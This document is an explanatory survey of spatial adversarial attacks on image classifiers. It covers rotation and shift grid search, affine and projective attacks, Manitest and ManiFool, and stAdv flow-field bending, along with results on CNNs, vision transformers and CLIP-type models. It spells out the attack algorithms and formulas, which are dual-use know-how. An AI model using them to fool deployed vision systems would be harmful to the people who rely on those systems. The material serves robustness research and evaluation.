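# Spatial and colour-shift adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and why robustness to bounded noise does not stop them

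## Adversarial images, bounded noise and the defences trained on it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns faint noise, which changes each pixel's value slightly, with a limit on the size of the changes. Classifiers also fail when an attacker rotates the picture, bends it a little or shifts its colours, and training against noise gives much less protection against these changes. Explaining why requires some technical tools, nearly all of which researchers first developed for noise.

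Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships, trucks | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs of many kinds of object | varies; rescaled, for instance to 299 × 299 | 1,000 |
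| ImageNet-100 | a subset of ImageNet | as ImageNet | 100 |

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) formed ImageNet-100 by taking every tenth ImageNet class in order of WordNet ID (WordNet is a database of English words). Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are thumbnails, so the results may not hold as strongly for full photographs.

### Logits, loss and the gradient

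A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for colour, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels in colour, so it is a point with 3,072 coordinates. The classifier turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

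A loss is a single number for how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. Two losses matter for attacks. Cross-entropy,

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

sits near zero when almost all the probability is on the right class and grows as probability leaks away from it. The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one, so its sign shows directly whether an attack has worked.

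Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image. That calculation gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. One such nudge does very little, but thousands of nudges in the right directions add up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early attack, moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts:

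$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

### What a threat model fixes

A threat model sets limits on what the attacker can do. Without limits, the attack is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

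Capabilities come down to a set of permitted images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual form: the attacker may submit any valid image whose distance from the original is at most $\varepsilon$. The distance is nearly always an $l_p$ norm of the difference $\delta$ between the two images, in one of two versions:

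$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An $l_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi allowed an $l_2$ distance of 1 on CIFAR-10, where the largest possible distance between two images is about 55. Other values of $p$ are possible, but Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers still default to 1, 2 or infinity, mostly without investigating the choice.

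The limit has to be small because each pixel can change independently. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that a large limit would let noise make the image incomprehensible. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) remark of one earlier evaluation that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Neither a classifier nor a person could do well on such images.

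*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A query-only attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, which is one form of black-box access. Another black-box method is to attack a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the real one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely, because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness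 to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) note that a spatial attack that tries many rotations and shifts needs only query access.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one large step and trusts that the loss keeps rising along it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks its direction at each:

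1. Start at the original image, or at a random point inside the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image and take a small step that raises the loss. Under an $l_\infty$ limit the step follows the sign of the gradient; under $l_2$ it follows the gradient itself.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. For $l_\infty$ this is plain clipping: any value that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that range.

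The attacker then repeats the step and the projection. In symbols, for the $l_\infty$ case,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ the projection onto the permitted set $S$. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the set, because the loss can have many local maxima. The case for trusting it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss values. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks. They observed this similarity for noise inside an $l_\infty$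 ball, and it need not hold for other kinds of change.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a defence by writing both as one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on an image. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. Training approximates this by running PGD on each image against the current weights, then updating the weights on the altered images with their original labels. Each update changes the network, so earlier adversarial examples become outdated and the attack has to run again on every batch. With seven PGD steps per image, as in the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes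 roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

Even in early experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The large CIFAR-10 network of 2017 reached 95.2% on these images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with a limit of 8/255. Under a 20-step white-box PGD attack, the adversarially trained version kept 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". Results on MNIST were much better, at 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, with a limit of 0.3. The same researchers also tried training with the one-step FGSM attack at these large limits. The networks fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD, even though both attacks obey the same limit.

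The main variant of adversarial training is TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). Its loss combines an ordinary accuracy term with one that penalises how far the prediction moves under the worst permitted noise, and the designer can trade accuracy against robustness by changing the weight between them. The paper reported a white-box robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for the earlier defences in its comparison. A year later, Laidlaw and colleagues measured 52.5% for TRADES and 49.0% for plain adversarial training, using a different network and a stronger set of attacks.

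The min-max formula covers only the changes in $S$. If the inner maximum is low, no change in $S$ raises the loss much, but a change outside $S$ still might. Mądry and colleagues presented the $l_\infty$ ball as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research. Zhang and colleagues classed rotations, translations and deformations separately as "unrestricted attacks" and worked on bounded noise.

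### Scoring an attack or a defence

Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate, the share of images on which the attack produced an error. The two do not always add up to 100%, because many authors count success only over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For the CIFAR-10 network above, a robust accuracy of 45.8% corresponds to a success rate of 54.2% over all test images, but 47.5% over the 87.3% that it labelled correctly before the attack. When a defence is tested against several attacks, a stricter score is union accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack in a stated list. It can never exceed the robust accuracy under the most damaging attack.

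A weak attack also overstates a classifier's robust accuracy. PGD can fail when a network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with another white-box attack, FAB, and a query-only method, Square Attack, and it needs no tuning. When they ran it in 2020 on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. AutoAttack remains a popular test, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes. However, it tests bounded noise, so a good score does not show that a classifier is robust to rotation or recolouring.

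### Imperceptible, plausible or merely the same class

The limit on noise is so tight that researchers rarely have to ask which changes are fair. They do have to ask when the attacker may rotate or recolour the image, and they use at least three different standards to decide.

The strictest definition of an adversarial image requires an imperceptible change, meaning one that a viewer cannot detect when comparing the altered image with the original. Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation. Laidlaw and colleagues write the condition as $d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon^*$, where $d^*$ is how different the two images look to people. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so they substitute LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations.

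A plausible change may be obvious beside the original, as long as the altered image looks natural on its own. For example, a red car repainted blue counts as plausible if the paint looks real. The nearest category in Gilmer and colleagues' list is the non-suspicious input, which must look real to a person who has no original to compare it with, as is normal outside a laboratory.

The loosest standard is that a person would still assign the image to the same class. A garish sticker over part of a photograph meets this standard, though it is neither imperceptible nor plausible. Gilmer and colleagues give a related example in which someone evades an automatic copyright filter to stream a pay-per-view boxing match. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate clumsy cropping or an added border as long as they can still watch the match.

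Gilmer and colleagues use such cases to argue that research on small perturbations has mostly not modelled realistic attackers, few of whom need their changes to be invisible. That is a strong objection to noise limits as a security measure. It has less force if the aim is to learn where machine vision differs from human vision, because an invisible change that flips the label is the clearest evidence available. By 2024 the field had moved some way towards their position. *SoK* (2024) describes attacks as extending from the indistinguishable and content-preserving settings to non-suspicious and content-constrained ones. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy "under rotation" or "under recolouring" while placing different constraints on the attacker, which makes their results not comparable.

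### The gap in the l_p convention

Engstrom and colleagues describe a convention in earlier work that counts an altered image as a valid adversarial example if and only if its $l_p$ distance from the original is small enough. This convention assumes both that images a small distance apart look alike and that images which look alike are a small distance apart.

The claim that nearby images look alike holds only when the distance limit is tight. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran online studies with 399 people and showed that thresholds from earlier papers were loose enough to admit images that look different. In one study, they altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits, a small change by the $l_0$ count of altered pixels, and people named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. They designed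 those images to mislead people, and they stress that ordinary noise attacks may still be imperceptible.

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in $l_p$ distance. A photograph rotated by a few degrees looks like the same photograph, slightly crooked. But $l_p$ norms compare pixels at the same position, and rotation puts dark pixels where light ones were along every edge in the picture. The distance is therefore large, so the rotated image lies outside the ball $S$, and adversarial training on $S$ never included images like it.

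## Attacks by rotating and shifting the whole image

The simplest attack that leaves the $l_p$ ball turns the whole picture by some angle and slides it a short way. Engstrom and colleagues, in work first released in 2017, describe every such attack with three numbers: an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, moves to

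$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

For example, rotating an image by 30 degrees and shifting it 3 pixels horizontally moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (11.66, 5). Pixels rarely land on whole-number positions, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each value in the new image as a weighted average of the nearest values in the original. Any part of the frame that the moved image no longer covers turns black.

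The attacker may rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and shift by roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, which means 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Within those limits, the attacker looks for the setting that most increases the loss:

$$\max_{\delta u, \delta v, \theta} L(\theta_{\text{net}}, T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta), y),$$

where $T$ is the transformation and $\theta_{\text{net}}$ stands for the network's weights. This is the same kind of problem that PGD solves for noise, except that three numbers now move all the pixels together.

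### Gradient steps, a grid and random tries

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of finding a damaging combination of rotation angle and shifts. One of them, gradient search, starts from a random combination and takes 200 PGD steps, each scaled to 1% of the allowed range. It needs white-box access to the classifier and uses bilinear interpolation, which lets the attacker carry the gradient back from the pixels to the angle and shifts.

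The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 versions of the image, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels any of them. A similar search over noise is infeasible, because allowing just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give $2^{3072}$ combinations. Even with three parameters, the grid is fairly coarse, since neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart and neighbouring ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart. A worse setting may lie between grid points, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower than the accuracy measured on the grid.

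Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ settings at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. With $k = 10$ it needs only ten queries, so it takes little enough compute to use during training as well.

### How far standard models fall

The tests used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and ResNets (a common family of deeper convolutional networks) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives their accuracy in per cent after standard training.

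| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, both together | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The full grid of rotations and shifts reduces the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to almost zero, and training against bounded noise barely helps. Rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does on all three datasets, but combining them is much worse than using either alone. On MNIST, the classifier correctly identifies 71% of digits under the worst rotation and 90% under the worst shift, but only 26% when the attacker can use both.

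Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which show the network slightly shifted versions of each picture, so the standard figures already reflect some benefit from seeing shifted images. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without the crops, ImageNet accuracy under the full grid fell to 16.5%.

A single random rotation and shift lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, even though no attacker chooses it, and a carelessly held camera could produce much the same change. Vulnerability also varies a lot between images. If every image independently had a 61% chance of a correct label on each random try, under 1% of images would be classified correctly on all ten tries, but 20% are. Some images are classified correctly at nearly every setting, while a significant fraction are misclassified at a fifth or more of the settings in the grid.

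### Why gradients miss the damaging settings

The gradient search in the table is surprisingly weak. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps with full access to the network do about as much harm as one random guess, and ten random guesses do far more.

To find out why gradient search often misses rotations and shifts that fool a classifier, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as the angle and the horizontal shift varied. The surfaces are jagged, with many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest to its starting point and stops there, often at a setting where the classifier is still right. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction to follow. The angles that fool an ImageNet classifier on a picture also tend to come in separate patches, so the classifier can be wrong at one angle, right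 at a slightly larger one and wrong again at a larger one still.

For noise, by contrast, the many local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found have nearly the same loss, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that jaggedness is such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because these attacks have so few parameters. That seems plausible, since a search that stalls in one direction can usually still increase the loss in another if it has thousands of pixel values to adjust, but has few alternatives if it can adjust only the angle and two shifts.

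This makes gradient-based evaluation unreliable for rotations. On ImageNet, a network trained with random rotations and shifts labelled 65.96% of unaltered images correctly and 66.05% after the gradient attack, but only 32.9% after the grid search. A claim of robustness to a transformation with a few parameters therefore needs to be tested with a grid search, or at least a good number of random tries, and both take little compute.

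### Do the errors come from cropping?

Rotating a square image inside a square frame pushes its corners out of view, and shifting it cuts off a strip. The classifier may fail simply because part of the object is missing.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and training networks on the padded images. Accuracy still fell sharply, so lost content can't explain these errors. Under the full grid, the CIFAR-10 network fell from 91.8% to 6.6%, and the ImageNet network fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, about half the accuracy kept by the network trained without padding. Shifts alone, which only move the intact picture slightly on the canvas, lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy to 28.0%.

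The black areas left by rotating and shifting an image, which ordinary photographs don't have, do not alone explain the standard CIFAR-10 network's errors. Its accuracy under attack was 8.1% when the gaps were filled with black and 5.4% when they were filled with a mirror image of the picture's edge. The filling did affect networks trained on rotated images. One that had seen only black filling was about 60% accurate against black-filled attacks and 41% against mirrored ones, so its robustness evidently depended partly on the filling used in training.

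### Is a 30-degree rotation a small change?

Engstrom and colleagues describe their limits as relatively small, chosen to keep the altered image visually similar to the original. That is a fair description of the shifts but a generous one of the rotations. A pixel in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image is about 23 pixels from the centre, and a 30-degree rotation moves it nearly 12 pixels, while the largest shift in one direction moves it 3. Anyone comparing the rotated image with the original would see the difference immediately, and in many photographs a sloping horizon would reveal the rotation even without the original. An image rotated this far is visibly altered and often implausible, but it still meets the loosest standard because a person would give it the same label.

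The 2.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a worst case over a range that includes obvious tilts, so it isn't directly comparable to accuracy under invisible noise. But small spatial changes can also fool a classifier. The best evidence comes from work that looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label, instead of the worst one within a fixed range.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

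Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with the first observation that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard wanted to know how far an image must be moved before the classifier changes its answer, which requires a way to measure distance between transformations. Rotations are measured in degrees and shifts in pixels, so adding the two makes no sense. The $l_2$ distance between the original and transformed images is not much better, because once a shape no longer overlaps its original position, moving and turning it further adds nothing to the distance.

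Fawzi and Frossard instead treat all the transformed versions of an image as points on a curved surface. They measure the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along that surface from the original to the transformed version, found by adding up the small $l_2$ changes on the way. Dividing this distance by the norm of the original image gives the score, so a score of 1.5 means that the accumulated change is one and a half times that norm. Manitest searches a grid of transformations outward from the original, always visiting the nearest unvisited one next, and stops at the first that changes the label. A classifier's invariance score is the average over many images, and a higher score means greater invariance.

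On MNIST, a convolutional network had an invariance score of 1.5 for combined shifts, rotations and changes of scale, while a simple linear classifier scored 0.6. Classifiers with similar accuracy could differ in invariance. A classifier built on scattering transforms, which use fixed filters designed to tolerate deformation, scored 2.1 for shifts against the network's 1.7, although the two had almost the same error rate on ordinary digits. Scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much lower. For images with average or lower scores, Fawzi and Frossard judged the difference between the original and the altered picture "hardly perceptible". This was their own impression, not the result of a test with viewers, but it suggests that the networks misclassify many CIFAR-10 images at tilts well below 30 degrees. These networks were also weak by later standards, with error rates of 23% to 36%.

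Manitest becomes very slow as the number of parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced its exhaustive exploration with gradient steps in a method called ManiFool. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the direction in pixel space that most quickly lowers the score of the current label relative to a rival label.
2. Keep only the part of that direction that some small rotation, shift or other permitted transformation can produce (mathematically, project it onto the tangent space of the surface).
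3. Apply the corresponding transformation and check whether the label has changed.

ManiFool repeats this for the most probable rival labels and returns the smallest transformation that worked. On MNIST, with shifts, rotation and scaling combined, it took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 29.5 for Manitest. This speed made it feasible to test ImageNet networks. In one example, an affine change too small to notice makes AlexNet, an early deep network, label a sorrel horse as a basset hound. Within a family of networks, deeper ones were more invariant, but depth was not the only factor, because the 18-layer ResNet was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG. Kanbak and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on ManiFool's images. One extra pass raised its invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for randomly transformed images.

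Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool comes close to finding the smallest transformation that fools a network, because gradients performed poorly in their own tests. On MNIST, however, ManiFool's average distances were only 1% to 9% longer than those Manitest found. ManiFool may do better than the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues partly because it keeps going until the label changes, whereas their search has to succeed within a fixed range. Still, the MNIST comparison used a small network on handwritten digits. For ImageNet, ManiFool's distances are best read as upper limits on the smallest fooling transformation, so the networks could be more fragile than the scores suggest.

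### Scaling, slanting and other affine changes

Rotation and shift are special cases of an affine transformation, which maps straight lines to straight lines and keeps parallel lines parallel. The general version has six free numbers:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} a_{11} & a_{12} & a_{13} \\ a_{21} & a_{22} & a_{23} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

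The last column holds the shifts. The other four numbers together determine rotation, enlargement, stretching in one direction and shearing, which slants the picture the way italics slant a letter. Kanbak and colleagues also attacked with projective transformations, which make a flat picture look as if it were viewed from an angle.

More parameters give the attacker more possible transformations, but soon make grid search impractical. Trying ten values for each of the six affine parameters takes a million queries per image. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) returned to gradient steps. They let the attacker both change the affine parameters and displace individual pixels, and they plot a much smoother loss surface for the combined attack. They conclude that the combination largely removes the obstacle that Engstrom and colleagues encountered. But on a CIFAR-10 image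 the pixel displacements contribute 2,048 parameters and the affine transformation only six, so the surface could look smooth because of the displacements while the rotations remain as hard to search as before. A smooth plot is also weaker evidence than a comparison with exhaustive search, which first revealed the problem.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, search for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling without using gradients. Their tool, GeoRobust, treats the permitted angles, shifts and scales as a box. It queries the classifier at the centre, cuts the box into thirds, and keeps dividing the pieces that could still contain the worst combination, while keeping the rest for possible later division. If the network's output cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the settings vary, the search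 will eventually get arbitrarily close to the worst combination, although it may need as many queries as a full grid. In practice it took a few seconds per image on a 50-layer ResNet. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width.

A search that finds no successful attack proves robustness only if it comes with this kind of guarantee. Formal verification seeks to prove robustness by bounding the values each pixel can take over the whole range of transformations. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightened these bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its method resolved up to 32% more test cases than earlier methods.

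### Vision transformers and CLIP-type models

Two later developments might have made the networks in the 2017 experiments irrelevant. One is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them as a sequence. The other is training on very large collections of images, as with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, or DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels.

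In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested such models with realistic shifts. They cut a 224-pixel window out of a 256-pixel image and moved it, so that one side lost a strip of the scene and the other gained one, as when a camera turns slightly. They used only images in which the object stayed fully in view. With a shift size of one pixel, an attacker could change DINOv2's label on about 7% of images and that of open-CLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, on 15%. At nine pixels, 4% of the image width, these rates rose to 16% and 35%. The rate for an ordinary 50-layer ResNet was 30%, so open-CLIP's two billion training images gave it no advantage here.

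The internal representations changed more than the labels did. Shifman and Weiss used each model's output vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and a one-pixel shift changed the result for roughly 40% of images. The test is strict, because two pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to a third. This instability matters mainly where other software uses the vectors directly.

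Transformers are particularly vulnerable to shifts. Moving the picture by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and the network also adds a positional encoding, which marks where each patch sits. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) let an attacker choose among all whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction on ImageNet. Pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller XCiT-Nano. A redesigned XCiT-Small, with filtering that makes its output nearly independent of the picture's position, lost only half a percentage point but took about seven times as long to train. When they moved the crop window instead, as Shifman and Weiss had done, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any of the other designs.

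The recent evidence on rotation is less direct. *Dithering Defense* (2026), a paper on cleaning up attacked images, includes rotation among its possible clean-up steps. It reports that on unattacked images, this step lowered a vision foundation model's classification score from 94.9 to 82.6 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The step did not search for the worst angle, so an attacker could presumably lower the score further. *What DINO saw* (2026) turned images by 90 degrees, a far larger change than Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and measured how well a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 could mark out the objects in them. The overlap with the correct outlines dropped from 0.76 to 0.46, while a wrap-around shift left it unchanged.

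Removing positional encoding did not help in the DINOv2 experiment, where the variant without it did slightly worse under the 90-degree turn, at 0.44. The content of each patch is still rotated when the position signal is gone. Positional encoding may still contribute to the problem, since *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) argues that it makes exact consistency under rotation hard to build into a transformer.

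Larger vision-language models can fail at an even simpler task. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested such models on pairs of written characters, asking whether one was a rotated copy of the other. For characters from the Malayalam script, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" every time, so it missed every true pair and rejected every false one. Adding an image showing a grid of rotations raised its accuracy on the true pairs from 0% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on the false pairs from 100% to 66%. Because this is a matching task rather than classification, these results can't be compared directly with the earlier robust accuracy figures.

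## Attacks by bending the image pixel by pixel

Rotating and shifting an image moves all its pixels according to three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. A more flexible attack moves each pixel by its own small amount, which can make a wheel rim bulge slightly or the stroke of a digit lean. The attacker then has thousands of numbers to adjust, and gradient search works very well, although it did badly on rotations.

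The best-known attack of this kind is stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Most later bending attacks keep its basic method and change either which part of the image bends or the limit on how far it bends.

### Flow fields and bilinear interpolation

A flow field holds two numbers for each pixel $i$ of the altered image, $\Delta u^{(i)}$ and $\Delta v^{(i)}$. They point from that pixel back to the place in the original image that supplies its value:

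$$u^{(i)} = a_i + \Delta u^{(i)}, \qquad v^{(i)} = b_i + \Delta v^{(i)},$$

where $(a_i, b_i)$ is the pixel's own position.

Working backwards like this gives every pixel of the altered image exactly one value. If the field instead pushed pixels forward, some would land on top of each other and leave holes elsewhere.

The source location usually falls between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, as the rotation attacks do. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the four pixels around the location, the formula is

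$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})} x^{(q)} \left(1 - |u^{(i)} - u^{(q)}|\right)\left(1 - |v^{(i)} - v^{(q)}|\right).$$

Each of the four values gets more weight the closer it lies to the source location. For example, a sharp vertical edge might have a pixel of grey level 40 on the left and one of 240 on the right. If the flow field makes the left pixel take its value from a quarter of a pixel further right, its new value is $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 240 = 90$. The displacement is too small to see as movement, but it changes the pixel by 50 levels, whereas an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 would allow a change of at most 8. The same displacement would change nothing if both pixels were 40.

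The weights in the formula vary continuously with the displacements, so an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the flow field, just as with the angle and shifts in a rotation attack.

### The loss, the smoothness penalty and the solver

stAdv is a targeted attack: the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and looks for the flow field $f$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

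The first term is the targeted version of the margin loss, borrowed from an earlier noise attack by Carlini and Wagner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t, \; \kappa\right),$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits for the altered image. Xiao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0. The term is then positive as long as some other class outscores the target and stays at zero once the target wins. From that point only the second term can still improve, so the solver has reason to smooth the field until the label is close to flipping back.

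The second term compares the displacement of each pixel $p$ with those of its neighbours $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f) = \sum_p \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)})^2 + (\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)})^2}.$$

The smoothness penalty is low when neighbouring pixels move together and high when they move differently. The weight $\tau$ sets how much smoothness matters relative to fooling the classifier, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments.

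One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Build the altered image from the current flow field by bilinear interpolation.
2. Run the classifier on it and compute both terms.
3. Compute the gradient of their sum with respect to every displacement.
4. Update the field with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. A line search shortens any step that fails to lower the objective enough.

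There is no projection step, because there is no permitted set to return to. That is the main structural difference from PGD.

### Results on undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues' attack made three small MNIST networks assign the chosen wrong class to 99.95% to 100% of digits. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a 32-layer ResNet and 98.84% against a wide ResNet with about a hundred times as many parameters, so size gave almost no protection. Noise-trained networks resist the attack better, though far from completely.

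These rates are less impressive than they look, because an attack with no limit on its changes should nearly always succeed eventually. The amount of bending it needed matters more. In a second round of experiments, Xiao and colleagues searched for the weight $\tau$ that gave the smallest successful deformation. The root-mean-square displacement was 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 on photographs resembling ImageNet. These values can hardly be in pixels, because displacements that small would leave a photograph almost unchanged. If they are fractions of the image's width, they come to about a pixel on MNIST and under a tenth of a pixel on the other two. In a viewer study, people rated the bent photographs nearly as realistic as the originals.

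The displacements are concentrated at the edges of objects. In a "0" that the network classifies as a "2", the arrows of the flow field appear along the digit's stroke, sometimes pointing in different directions. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow falls on the bike whether the target class is goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat, and the choice of target changes the direction of the arrows much more than their location.

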